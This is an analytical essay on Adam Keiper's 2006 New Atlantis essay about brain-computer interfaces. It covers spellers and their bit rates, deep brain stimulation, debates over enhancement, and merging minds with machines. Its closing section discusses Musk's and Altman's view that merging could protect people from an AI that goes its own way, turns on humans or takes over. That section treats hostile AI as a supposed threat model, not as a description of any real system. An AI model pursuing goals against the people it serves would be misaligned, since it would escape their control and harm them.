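# Adam Keiper's "The Age of Neuroelectronics" and The New Atlantis on merging minds with machines

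## What the essay is and what it surveys

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Most people who build BCIs want to help patients, for example by letting someone with near-total paralysis write a letter or move a robotic arm. A few enthusiasts hope for merging, in which a human mind and a computer or an AI join so closely that they work as one.

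Adam Keiper, the managing editor of the American quarterly The New Atlantis, published his long essay *The Age of Neuroelectronics* there in Winter 2006. It covers both the devices and the hope of merging minds with machines. "Neuroelectronics" is Keiper's word for the whole field that connects nervous systems to electronic devices, and he uses "brain-machine interface" for what others call a BCI. He welcomed the devices as medicine but rejected merging. He was writing against the transhumanists, whose movement wants technology to take people beyond present human limits. Neuralink and others have since revived the idea of merging, partly as a protection against powerful AI, an argument Keiper did not consider.

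### Keiper and The New Atlantis

The essay is 38 pages long and opened the issue. The New Atlantis (2006) grouped it with two other pieces under the heading "Man, Mind, and Machines". In one, Mark Halpern attacked the idea of thinking computers through a discussion of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. In the other, Charles T. Rubin reviewed four recent books on transhumanism.

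The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, founded The New Atlantis in 2003. In the center's launch announcement, *The New Atlantis Journal Launches* (2003), the editor Eric Cohen complained that policymakers knew too little about science and that scientists thought too little about the consequences of their work. *Welcome to The New Atlantis*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, praised the new journal but found Cohen's first editorial more sceptical of technology than it needed to be. The editors seem not to have minded that reputation, since on the journal's twentieth anniversary they summed up its record as "throwing cold water on utopianism" (The New Atlantis, 2023). The journal had changed owners on 1 January 2018, when the Center for the Study of Technology and Society took sole charge (Ethics and Public Policy Center, *The New Atlantis Becomes Independent*,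 2018). The New Atlantis lists Keiper as a cofounder and as its editor from 2007 to 2017.

None of this makes Keiper wrong about the technology, but the journal has editors rather than scientific referees review its articles. Keiper said so in a 2016 email about a different article, which Warren Throckmorton reproduced in *The Editor of The New Atlantis Responds to My Critique*. He added that the journal checked facts with special rigour on technical subjects, and that he was neither a scientist nor a physician. So the essay is well-informed journalism. It draws some of its cases from the scientific literature and others from newspapers and company websites, and Keiper usually makes clear which. In April 2006 the blog Mind Hacks pointed readers to the essay in a notice also titled *The Age of Neuroelectronics*, which called it "comprehensive" but did not assess it further.

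### Record, decode, act

A BCI that reads the brain works in three steps. Electrodes record electrical activity from neurons, the brain's signalling cells. A computer then decodes the recording, working out what the person is trying to do or say. Finally, a machine acts on the result by moving a cursor, typing a letter or closing a robotic hand. The user watches what happens and adjusts, so practice matters a lot. *Brain–Computer Interface Technology* (2003), a summary of a meeting that drew 92 researchers from 38 groups, treats the "translation algorithm" that does the decoding as the central element of every BCI.

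A 1963 experiment, which Keiper thinks may be the earliest of its kind, shows the three steps in a very simple form. The neuroscientist William Grey Walter gave a remote control for a slide projector to patients who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The remote control was fake, and the projector instead responded to the patients' brain signals, which the electrodes picked up and an amplifier strengthened. There was little to decode because the only possible command was "next slide". The patients were startled because the slide kept changing just before they felt they had decided to press the button.

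Researchers in 2006 disagreed, with some ill will on both sides, about where to place electrodes. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger was making reliable EEG recordings through intact skulls by 1929. The method needs no surgery, but the skull distorts the signals, which come from a great many neurons at once.

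Keiper explains the difficulty by comparing it to eavesdropping on a neighbour's dinner party. The guests speak a language you do not know, the curtains are shut and the stereo is blaring. By listening at the window you could probably tell whether the guests are bored or excited, and perhaps whether they are discussing food or sport, but you could not follow a sentence. You might also flash a bright light at the window to see how they react.

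An implanted electrode sits inside the brain and picks up the activity of a very small number of neurons. Keiper does not extend the comparison to implants, but in its terms an implant is a microphone next to one or two of the guests. The sound is much clearer, but the language is still foreign, and someone has had to break into the house to place the microphone. Niels Birbaumer, a German researcher who works on EEG, said that his patients would rather communicate slowly than have a hole in the head.

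### A speller at 0.2 bits per second

In the 1980s, Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin used visual flashes to let people spell without moving, a system they described in *Talking off the top of your head* (1988). They relied on the P300, an involuntary wave that appears in the EEG a fraction of a second after an unexpected event.

The user looks at a screen that displays the alphabet and some other symbols and commands. *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers* (2018) describes the layout as a grid of six rows and six columns. The rows and columns flash one at a time in random order while the user focuses on the letter they want and counts its flashes. Only two of every twelve flashes include that letter, one for its row and one for its column, and because they are rare, they produce the P300 wave. The computer repeats the flashes until the wave stands out from the background, finds the row and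 column that caused it, and types the letter where they cross.

Farwell and Donchin put the speed at 2.3 characters a minute, or one character every 26 seconds. To compare that with other devices it helps to convert it into bits per second, a measure of how much information passes through a channel each second. One bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Five such questions can pick out one symbol from 32, and six can pick out one from 64, so a grid of 36 needs slightly more than five:

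- log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits per character
- 2.3 characters per minute × 5.17 bits ≈ 11.9 bits per minute
- 11.9 bits ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 0.20 bits per second

The figures in *Talking off the top of your head* are 12.0 bits per minute and 0.20 bits per second, so the sums agree.

This rate is slightly too high because it assumes every selection is correct. *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers* gives the accuracy as 95%. At that accuracy, with errors spread evenly over the other 35 symbols, each selection carries about 4.6 bits and the rate drops to roughly 0.18 bits per second. More importantly, Farwell and Donchin tested healthy volunteers and worked out the speed afterwards from recordings, and no locked-in person had yet typed anything with the system.

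However, the rate Keiper quoted, 2.3 characters a minute, was already old. In *The Mental Prosthesis* (2000), Donchin and colleagues had reported 7.8 characters a minute, also from an offline analysis with a six-by-six grid. That is at most 0.67 bits per second, before deducting for errors. Keiper's readers therefore got a somewhat gloomier picture of EEG spelling than the literature supported, though even at the newer rate a sixty-character sentence would take nearly eight minutes.

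### The field in 2006

The devices that had reached large numbers of patients by 2006 send signals into the nervous system. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons permanently implant an electrode deep in the brain and run a wire under the skin to a unit in the chest that supplies electrical pulses. American regulators approved it for Parkinson's disease and essential tremor in 1997, and for dystonia, another movement disorder, in 2003. According to Keiper, more than 30,000 people with movement disorders had received the implants, and most had apparently benefited. He is enthusiastic about the treatment ("it really works") but says bluntly that nobody knew why it worked. The pulses may inhibit troublesome neurons, or they may excite or regulate neurons that were not firing properly. Researchers could not agree on whether the effect involved a few cells or entire systems.

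The pulses could also alter mood, as José Delgado and others had shown decades before with cruder electrodes. Doctors had tried deep brain stimulation on a few dozen people with severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and it had helped several but cured none. One Belgian patient liked one setting for ordinary days and another for parties, where it made her livelier and more articulate. That sounds like enhancement, the use of technology to improve a healthy person rather than treat illness or disability. Keiper thought deliberate enhancement of this kind was a remote prospect, because surgery was risky and expensive and doctors understood the effects so poorly that an attempt to increase someone's creativity might just as easily reduce it.

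Cochlear implants were more common still; more than 80,000 people had used one. They are neuroprostheses, devices that replace a lost function of the nervous system, and they restore some hearing by stimulating nerves in the ear directly. About 300 other people, whose auditory nerves were damaged, had brainstem implants, which produced much worse sound. Artificial vision had brought very small improvements to a handful of patients, and Keiper called the research "utterly primitive".

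Devices that read the brain had reached far fewer people. Most of the interest lay in locked-in syndrome, a condition in which an alert person is almost or completely unable to move or speak. Birbaumer had gone furthest with EEG. His patients learned to raise or lower slow changes in their brain's voltage to move a cursor and select letters. *Brain Computer Interfaces, a Review* (2012) reports that two people with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a degenerative disease that causes paralysis, reached about two characters a minute this way. Birbaumer's best-known patient was Hans-Peter Salzmann, a former lawyer, who chose a letter by imagining drawing a bow and then the arrow flying off. After months of training he could compose letters, and later he sent emails and used the web. Birbaumer had more than a dozen other patients, and none did as well.

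One of them, Elias Musiris, a Peruvian businessman with ALS, could no longer even blink. In 2002, after several days of practice, he answered yes-or-no questions and spelled his own name. Keiper says that no one in that state had ever communicated before, but he cites a New Yorker profile of Birbaumer, which is rather thin support for so large a claim.

Implants that read the brain were rarer than EEG systems. Philip Kennedy of Emory University had designed an electrode in a tiny glass cone. Neurons grow into the cone, which shelters the electrode from scar tissue and keeps it from shifting. Kennedy's second patient, Johnny Ray, a former drywall contractor who was locked in after a stroke, received the implant in March 1998. Within months he could move a cursor across a screen by imagining moving his hand. Eventually he could spell, using the implant to move the cursor and twitching his shoulder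 to make each selection. When someone asked what he felt as he moved the cursor, he spelled out "NOTHING". His doctors took this to mean that he no longer needed to imagine moving his hand.

The other system was BrainGate, developed by John Donoghue's team at Brown University, which used an implant the size of a sweet with 96 electrodes. Two people had it when Keiper wrote. The first, Matthew Nagle, had lost the use of his arms and legs in a stabbing, and surgeons implanted the device in June 2004. The electrodes contacted an estimated 50 to 150 neurons, about a dozen of which supplied the useful signals. Nagle could use those signals to move a cursor, change the volume on a television, switch lights on and off, and open and close a simple robotic hand.

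Animals had done better. Miguel Nicolelis and John Chapin had trained rats to work a lever, and then monkeys to work a jointed robotic arm, by brain signals alone. One of Andrew Schwartz's monkeys had fed itself with such an arm. Keiper found the work impressive but doubted that it would lead to anything like a natural limb. A human arm has seven degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and a hand has twenty-two, and he thought dexterous control required more information than either muscle signals or any BCI developed from those of 2006 could supply. He allowed that the user could avoid part of the problem by giving a general order, such as "grasp the cup", and leaving a computer in the hand to adjust the grip.

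### Four obstacles

Keiper describes four interlocking obstacles between these experiments and a treatment that thousands of patients could use. They apply to implants that read the brain.

Keiper expected rapid progress in the design of implants. He predicted that implants with thousands of electrodes would be tested within a few years, and thought the devices would probably become smaller and wireless. But each improvement could bring its own problems. A wireless implant, for example, might produce heat effects that earlier devices did not.

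Making implants last was a harder problem. Most stopped performing well after a few months in a real brain, though electrodes in a few test animals had lasted more than five years. An implant's lifespan matters to someone deciding whether to have brain surgery, because a locked-in patient may spend months learning to control a cursor, only for the signal to fade at about the time they master it.

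Researchers also still disagreed about which parts of the brain gave the most useful signals, and they needed better ways to decode what they recorded. Finally, anyone who wanted to sell an implant would have to establish standard procedures and satisfy government regulators about safety and consent.

Despite these obstacles, Keiper wrote that implants would in time be worthwhile for a great many patients. In 2006, however, they made sense "for almost no one". They were risky, expensive, tiring to use and not very accurate, and they took a lot of training. He expected that for years to come, a patient who could still move a single finger would have more control over the world than any BCI could offer.

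Keiper's verdict applied to implants that read the brain; he had just praised deep brain stimulation, which tens of thousands of people were using. His evidence on implants that read the brain came from two BrainGate patients and Kennedy's small group, which hardly seems enough to justify a more optimistic conclusion. He thought only some locked-in patients stood to gain enough to justify the surgery. By that standard, Matthew Nagle, who had the most famous implant of the day, did not need it, because he could talk and even gave interviews.

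## The case against merging: Keiper and The New Atlantis

Keiper has a low opinion of the implants of 2006, but his objection to merging does not depend on it. In the last two parts of his New Atlantis essay, he allows that the devices may improve enormously and asks what people should want from them. He answers with several claims and supports some much better than others.

Keiper starts by declining to forecast. The transhumanists hoped to send thoughts from one brain to another, delete unwanted memories and eventually transfer or copy a person's mind to a computer, which is known as mind uploading. Keiper thought this required science so remote from the present that judging its plausibility was "a fool's errand". That seems fair after more than thirty pages on how little anyone could yet do with an electrode. But in the next paragraph he doubts that any machine will ever equal the human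 mix of "excellence, depravity, dignity, and uncertainty", which is also a forecast about the distant future and is open to the same objection.

Keiper thought the serious questions lay in the "middle range", some years off, when safer surgery and better implants would turn a desperate therapy into an ordinary enhancement. This is his best-argued claim. His example is a device that stimulates the vagus nerve in the neck, which doctors mainly used for epilepsy. In July 2005 American regulators approved it as a last resort for depression, and its maker, Cyberonics, reportedly hired hundreds of salespeople to reach four million patients whom other treatments had failed. Keiper asked how long "last resort" would keep its meaning once an ambitious company, desperate patients and a growing number of trained surgeons had found each other. He admitted that it might never happen, because surgery could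 stay too dangerous or better drugs could overtake it. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't depend on anyone holding transhumanist beliefs. He warns us not to become something worse while trying to become something better, but that gives surgeons and regulators little guidance.

Keiper's moral argument depends mostly on his two remaining claims, that the wish to merge is shallow and that a human being is not a machine.

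### Naam's shared feelings

Keiper was referring to the wish of Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft software developer who had recently published *More Than Human*. In the proposal Keiper quotes from the book, Naam begins by noting that we have to guess what the people we love are feeling. He suggests that a neural prosthesis could take information from the emotional centres of your spouse's or child's brain and send it wirelessly to the part of your own brain that handles empathy. You would sense the feeling instead of inferring it, as an unusually perceptive person seems to, and you could turn the sense up or down as you liked.

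Naam goes further, suggesting that couples could exchange everything they saw, heard and felt, including during sex, and would find greater intimacy than they had ever known. Because the signals would be digital, he suggests, people could also record an experience, relive it later, and share it with a dozen friends or a thousand strangers.

In a brief reply, Keiper called the vision unattractive, a world where you can snoop on your children, learn what it is like to have sex with yourself and broadcast your sexual encounters. He dismissed these aspirations as "shallow, solipsistic" and far from what mature people hope for and fear.

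Most of this is distaste. "Solipsistic" is an odd charge against a proposal whose first example is understanding your own family. But the word "snoop" suggests an argument that Keiper could have developed. In Naam's opening example, the person who receives the feelings controls the dial, and Naam doesn't say in the passage whether the child can switch off the transmitter. A small child cannot meaningfully consent to this, and a teenager needs to be able to keep some feelings from their parents. This objection holds even for a reader who finds the rest of Naam's picture delightful.

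A later essay in the journal, *Humanism and Transhumanism*, makes a better case that such wishes are shallow. It uses "inwardness" for the inner life that people develop by struggling with their limits, sometimes failing, and reflecting on the result. Inwardness depends on a fairly clear sense of where the self ends and the world begins, and neuroelectronics would remove some of the limits that shape it. On this view, Naam's couple would lose the practice of working each other out, because they would never have to guess. That would be a real loss, though perhaps a small one compared with the misunderstandings they would avoid.

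The bioethicist Leon Kass thought distaste could count as a reason, and in 1997 he wrote of the "wisdom of repugnance" in an argument against human cloning. Charles Rubin later defended Kass in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of a 2023 book by Adam Kirsch. Rubin wrote that repugnance should be a "spark" for rational discussion and not a substitute for it. Keiper's reply to Naam fails by that standard because he expresses distaste without going on to rational discussion. The libertarian writer Ronald Bailey had already used Kass's reasoning to defend enhancement in *The Case for Enhancing People* (2011). If a gut reaction against a technology is a reason for caution, Bailey argued, then the nearly universal longing for a longer and healthier life is a preliminary reason to pursue one.

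### Delgado's patient

Keiper had a stronger reason for worry in one of the alarming stories he tells earlier in the essay about mid-century brain research. In his 1969 book *Physical Control of the Mind*, the Yale neuroscientist José Delgado described stimulating a patient's internal capsule, a band of nerve fibres deep in the brain, with an electric current. The patient turned his head and slowly moved his body to one side or the other, as if looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times on two days, with similar results.

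The patient thought the movements were his own. Whenever someone asked what he was doing, he had a sensible answer: he was looking for his slippers, he had heard a noise, he was restless, or he was looking under the bed.

When Delgado stimulated another patient's left parietal cortex, the man's right hand closed into a fist and stayed closed until the five-second stimulation ended. The patient knew that he had not moved it himself. Delgado then warned him that the current was coming and asked him to keep his fingers straight, but he could not. "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," he said. Whether a patient noticed the interference seems to have depended on which part of the brain Delgado stimulated.

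Delgado allowed for two explanations of why the man with the slippers moved. The current might have turned the man's head, leaving him to invent a reason afterwards. Or it might have caused a hallucination, such as a noise, that gave him a genuine reason to look. He would have been wrong about why he moved in the first case and about what was in the room in the second. Either way, he could not detect the electrode by examining his own thoughts.

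Delgado suspected that stimulation could produce wants as well as movements. When he stimulated a cat, it would raise a hind leg and keep purring, shifting its weight to stay balanced. If the researchers held the leg down, the cat stopped purring and struggled, which suggested to Delgado that the current had made it want to lift the leg.

This matters for any device that alters what people want. A user may regard an altered want as their own and defend it with good reasons, so their approval is weak evidence that the change was good for them. Doctors would need other evidence, such as how the person behaved before, what their family noticed, and what they say when the device is off. The last check would be hardest with someone who had merged with a machine, because switching the machine off might remove part of the person whose opinion the doctors wanted.

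The evidence is slight. It comes from six trials on one patient, and making someone turn their head is very different from choosing their goals. Delgado himself wrote that he could not predict what would happen when he stimulated a new site, that the movements usually had no purpose, and that nobody was likely to steer an animal through a planned act such as opening a gate. He still called for a programme of brain research that would eliminate irrational violence and create a "psychocivilized society". Keiper pointed out that nothing of the kind had happened. Researchers steered rats by remote control in 2002, but he thought this was barely an advance on experiments from the 1950s.

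Lukas Meier is more worried in *Mind Control* (2025), a discussion paper from Harvard's Carr Center. He compares BCIs with MKUltra, the illegal programme in which the CIA tried between 1953 and 1973 to force confessions and manipulate behaviour. The agency experimented on thousands of people, some without their consent or even their knowledge. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat*, the experimenters played recordings to subjects in drugged sleep and gave others strong electric shocks several times a day for weeks. Some lost important memories or the ability to walk unaided. Meier concludes that BCIs could achieve some of what MKUltra attempted, and that interest in mind control has not gone away.

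One of Meier's cases resembles Delgado's. In 2006 a patient with no criminal record broke into a parked car while a deep brain stimulator was on, and returned to normal when the stimulation stopped. But Meier told the Harvard Gazette that nobody could produce such an effect at will or accurately predict which stimulation would cause it. Delgado had reported much the same limit 56 years earlier. In MKUltra, a government tried mind control and failed. Meier supports further development of BCIs in the United States, partly to stay ahead of the country's adversaries.

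### From cure to enhancement

Keiper's middle range depends on a step from medicine to enhancement, and Rubin examined how advocates argue for that step. His review *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, in the same issue of The New Atlantis, covered Naam's book and three others. He found a similar sales pitch in all four, which he called "bait and switch". The advocate begins with disabled people, which wins sympathy and reduces disgust. Hardly anyone wants a socket in their head, but someone who cannot otherwise move or speak might. The advocate then says that whatever restores a lost ability can also extend a normal one, so if a computer can give sight to the blind, it can let everyone else see colours that are now invisible.

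He also noticed that the appeal to disability assumes some standard of normal health. If we can use that standard to decide when to use a technology, we could also use it to decide when to stop. Michael Chorost, who wrote one of the four books, was happy that his cochlear implant brought his hearing closer to normal, and he did not complain that he still couldn't hear sounds that only dogs and whales can hear. His example shows that a person can hold such a standard, but not that anyone has to. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Bailey cites, counts literacy and numeracy as enhancements, and few people think we should have stopped before developing them.

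Rubin is more persuasive about what might come after enhancement. He thought pimps would use an implant that switched sexual desire on and off, and armies would use one that induced rage. James Hughes, who headed the World Transhumanist Association, had imagined a cybernetic conscience with a choice of moral settings, including Islamic law and Ayn Rand's selfishness. Rubin remarked that Hughes had overlooked the setting for a death camp guard. The case of Delgado's patient makes this a serious concern, since a person with that setting might sincerely defend it.

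Hughes and Naam would answer that nobody has to get an implant. *Humanism and Transhumanism* replies that enhanced people would set the standards and everyone else would have to keep up, as athletes have found with steroids. The journal still publishes on enhancement, though brain implants are not prominent in its recent work. In the summer of 2026, the ten newest titles in the embodiment listing on its *Mind & Human Nature* page covered subjects such as smartphones, virtual reality and a sports competition for doped athletes. None mentioned brain implants or Neuralink, although neuroscience has a separate listing.

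The journal also published the opposing view from Bailey, who argued in 2011 that greater abilities do not threaten love, friendship or virtue. He borrowed a question from the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel, who had asked whether the virtues were more common when people lived to 48 instead of 78, and whether that would be a reason to want shorter lives. The same question weakens the argument from inwardness, because people have been removing limits for centuries without any obvious loss of inner life. Bailey expected people to choose enhancements that increased their empathy and thought they would behave better as a result, which is in effect a defence of Naam's most modest proposal. He also argued that in a free society people who disagree about how to live must tolerate one another's choices. He asked opponents of enhancement to follow the Amish, who refuse many technologies but leave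 everyone else alone.

In *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, his reply to Bailey, Benjamin Storey granted that no sober modern citizen could dismiss Bailey's appeals to liberty, progress and virtue. But Bailey wrote mostly about long life and genes, and his case is weaker for devices in the brain. The argument for tolerating people's choices rests on those choices being their own, and a device that changes what people want puts that in doubt. Bailey also conceded that if an enhancement made people much more productive, a democracy would be tempted to impose it on everyone.

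The historian Nathaniel Comfort made a different objection in *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man* (2016), a review of Rubin's book *Eclipse of Man*. He thought Rubin's remedy, modesty, was too subjective to restrain anyone. "Scale back to where?" he asked. Keiper's closing advice has the same defect. Comfort preferred to argue from humility, on the grounds that each advance in science uncovers unsuspected complexity, so people who think they know enough to redesign themselves are probably wrong. In 1910 Mendelian genetics seemed to explain heredity completely, and people used it to justify sterilising others. Comfort was discussing human evolution, but his argument suits Keiper's evidence better than Keiper's own moral argument does, because surgeons were already relying on deep brain stimulation without knowing why it worked.

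Other critics disliked the journal's manner in general. In *The New Conservatives in Bioethics* (2006), the bioethicist Ruth Macklin saw it as representative of a movement she called "mean-spirited, mystical, and emotional", which she said claimed insight into ultimate truth while disavowing reason. Her article appeared at about the same time as Keiper's essay, so she was not answering him. Her description fits his dismissal of Naam fairly well, but not his account of the middle range. Hughes acknowledged that the journal's attacks on new technologies had been influential. He attributed public resistance to enhancement to a Puritan fear that control over the body makes sin easier. This may be true of some opponents, but it does not answer Rubin's point about manipulation. Jonathan Moreno, a liberal bioethicist, found the journal's vision very dark but agreed that people should worry about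 the ends of science as well as the means.

### Is the mind a machine?

Keiper expected people to take progress in BCIs as proof that the brain is just a computer and our thoughts just software. He rightly denied that this follows. As Quanta Magazine (2021) explained in *Quantized Columns*, researchers cannot read a neuron's activity like computer code even with an electrode in place. They use machine learning to find patterns that accompany a particular behaviour, much as a driver listens to the engine to know when to press the clutch. A working decoder therefore shows that certain signals go with certain intentions, but not what an intention is. The comparison doesn't rule out that the brain is a machine, though, since an engine is a machine whether or not the driver understands it.

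Keiper believed that people are "psychophysical unities", neither machines nor ghosts, with bodies and spirits that belong together. He asserts this without arguing for it. Delgado had concluded the opposite from his experiments and wrote of the "mythical 'I'". Keiper attributed this to Delgado's belief that everything about us is physical. Keiper could have replied that if mind and brain are one thing, a current in the brain ought to affect the mind. This answer is consistent, but it makes his view very hard to distinguish from Delgado's by experiment.

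Three years later, Ari Schulman, then an assistant editor, gave the question the journal's most careful treatment in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (2009). The essay starts by describing how engineers build computers in layers, from the transistors, through the machine's basic instructions, to the windows and icons the user sees. They design each layer so that we can explain what it does without mentioning the layers above or below, which is why the same program can run on very different machines. People who hope for mind uploading assume that the mind is such a program and the brain is the hardware it happens to run on.

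But nobody designed the brain, and Schulman saw no sign that it divides so neatly. Changes in brain chemistry alter thought, and thought alters the brain. He called the result a "tangled hierarchy". Copying a mind would require copying every level that affects it, and nobody knows how far down those levels go.

Schulman tested the idea on a thought experiment by Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who thought such copying possible. In it, surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with chips that send out the same signals. Pylyshyn argued that if copying the signals were not enough to copy the mind, you would probably go on talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it, a result he found astonishing. Schulman agreed that this would not happen if signals are all that matters about a neuron, but argued that otherwise the operation would slowly kill you. Engineers would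 also have to infer a neuron's specification from observation, since no designer can supply it. Schulman asked whether a copy that was 95% or even 99.9% accurate would be good enough, since small errors could accumulate across an entire brain.

Schulman left the question open and admitted that nobody had proved such copying impossible. His doubts also apply to Naam's proposal, because if feelings and memories do not form a separate layer, there may be no file to extract from one brain and send to another. He argued that even a perfect copy of a brain would not help unless someone understood it well enough to pick out the feeling.

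Some of Schulman's evidence is now out of date. He argued that researchers had failed for decades to describe the mind as a set of procedures, and that the longer they failed, the more confident we should be that it could not be done. In 2009 computers could not understand children's stories or keep up a convincingly human conversation. Ordinary chatbots now do both. Engineers trained these systems instead of writing out the rules of thought, so Schulman's point about explicit description partly stands, but a trained system is still a program running on a digital computer.

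In 2026 AI systems also proved mathematical results that mathematicians had sought for decades. This is strong evidence against any claim that machines cannot match people in intellectual skill. It is much weaker evidence about whether the systems experience anything, and they have no bodies. Keiper's forecast can still hold if he meant the whole mixture of a human life, including bodily needs and moral failings, as he probably did.

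He and Schulman defended that position in *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who hoped to build AI that would want to behave well. They imagined a robot babysitter looking after a child who asks for ice cream. The robot must weigh nutrition, the child's mood, the parents' wishes and how much force it may use if the child starts eating anyway. More computing power would help it predict the results, but not determine how much each result matters. They were right that calculation alone cannot guarantee good conduct, though parents hire human babysitters without that guarantee.

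Their other argument bears more directly on merging, though they mention merging only in passing. They borrowed from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that wanting begins with the needs of a living body, such as hunger and fear. They concluded that a machine without longings like ours could not understand us, and so could not be our friend. They do not show that only living things can have longings. Elon Musk and Sam Altman later favoured merging as a protection against AI, and someone who shares that view and accepts the premise could argue for joining the machine to a person, who does have longings. The case of Delgado's patient is a reason to hesitate before doing so, because he could not tell which of his reasons for looking around the room had come from the electrode.

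## The case for merging, and whether it would make AI safer

The enthusiasts Keiper criticised in 2006 mostly wanted to merge with machines because they expected a fuller life. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher, still makes that case. He predicts a "singularity" in which technology lets people exceed the limits of their biological brains, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil* he said he expected people to multiply their intelligence millions of times by 2045. He thinks the point of being human is to "expand who we are", and he considers the smartphone a barrier because it slows our access to AI.

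In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that hopes to build a BCI that doesn't require surgery. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that users would inhale charged nanoparticles, which magnetic coils in a cap would then control inside the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense had raised $27 million and was experimenting on mice. The cap it showed guests was a non-working mock-up.

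Fear of what AI might do gives Sam Altman and Elon Musk a further reason for merging. Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that superhuman AI would arrive unless we destroyed ourselves first. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should be on one team whose members care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

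Altman is now one of six co-founders of Merge Labs, "in a personal capacity" according to *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI's 15 January announcement that it was investing in the company. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported that the company had raised $252 million in total, with Bain Capital and Gabe Newell among the other investors. Merge Labs wants to observe neurons with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain. Proteins attached to the neurons would make their activity easier to detect, but the company has not explained how it would deliver them. Gene therapy is the obvious candidate, though no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

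The company plans to begin with medical trials and eventually sell to everyone. OpenAI's announcement describes the company's mission as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience", and does not argue that the product would protect anyone from AI. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that he wanted people to become more creative and understand more as AI grew more capable. These aims are much closer to Kurzweil's reason for merging than to the one Altman gave in 2017.

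### Musk's argument

Musk gave the fullest version of the safety argument in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a very long article from 2017 about his company. He did not set it out in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
2. People communicate too slowly to keep up with such an AI, so it will go its own way.
3. An implant with a high enough bandwidth removes that limit.
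4. The AI then becomes part of the person who has the implant.
5. Its goals therefore stay human.

Musk thought the more an AI was "other", the more likely it was to turn on us. He thought people who did not merge with it would probably end up useless or as something like a house cat, which he added would be a good outcome. When the interviewer objected that a computer would still think much faster than its owner, Musk conceded merging would not solve every problem but insisted it was "directionally correct".

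Many people who like the idea of merging hope for something weaker, that humans will stay relevant. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that people would struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until an implant can augment their intelligence. A BCI could satisfy this hope just by making people better at using AI, without changing the AI's goals. A hostile AI could still take over, even if people had been highly relevant until then.

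Musk's forecast about AI is the easiest part of his argument to accept, given what AI systems have already done in mathematics. The first problem is his claim about speed.

### Ten bits per second

Musk complains mainly that people output information slowly, since someone using a phone has to move two thumbs around a small screen. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2024), he imagined an AI that communicates at terabits per second, for which talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree". He thought Neuralink's users might reach a megabit per second in about five years.

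Two neuroscientists at Caltech think this gets the bottleneck wrong. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people get through when they do things. They counted only the differences that matter to the task. Pressing a different key changes the text, so it counts, whereas pressing the same key harder does not. For an expert typist the sum is:

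- 120 words per minute × 5 characters per word = 10 characters per second
- 10 characters per second × 1 bit per character ≈ 10 bits per second

A character counts as only about one bit here because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The usual method for spelling devices treats every symbol as equally likely, which gives a higher figure. Farwell and Donchin's speller, at 2.3 characters a minute, scores 0.20 bits per second by the usual method and about 0.04 by this one, so a BCI's advertised speed is not directly comparable with the typist's 10 bits per second.

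The typist's fingers may be the limit, as Musk would expect. To check, Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing about 65 bits. In one record attempt the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second with hardly any work for the hands. Competitors also tend to spend about as long inspecting the cube as solving it. If the hands were the bottleneck, inspection should be much quicker than solving.

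Memorising a shuffled pack of cards gives a similar result. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder did it in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister concluded that Musk, with his implant, would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. They call the belief that our minds hold far more than we can express "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and can easily mistake this for being able to do them all at once.

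The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Their table ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. But Musk's megabit per second is 20,000 times the top of that range, so his forecast fails even on the highest figure.

A better objection is that the tests may miss something. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* also questions whether 10 bits per second captures everything, though Paradromics develops BCIs and so has an interest in the answer. Musk argues that much of the brain's work is compressing rich concepts into a few syllables, which the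 listener must unpack. If so, an implant might send the whole concept. He also admits that the compression may be good for us, because it makes us pick out what matters, and that faster channels would probably make people more verbose.

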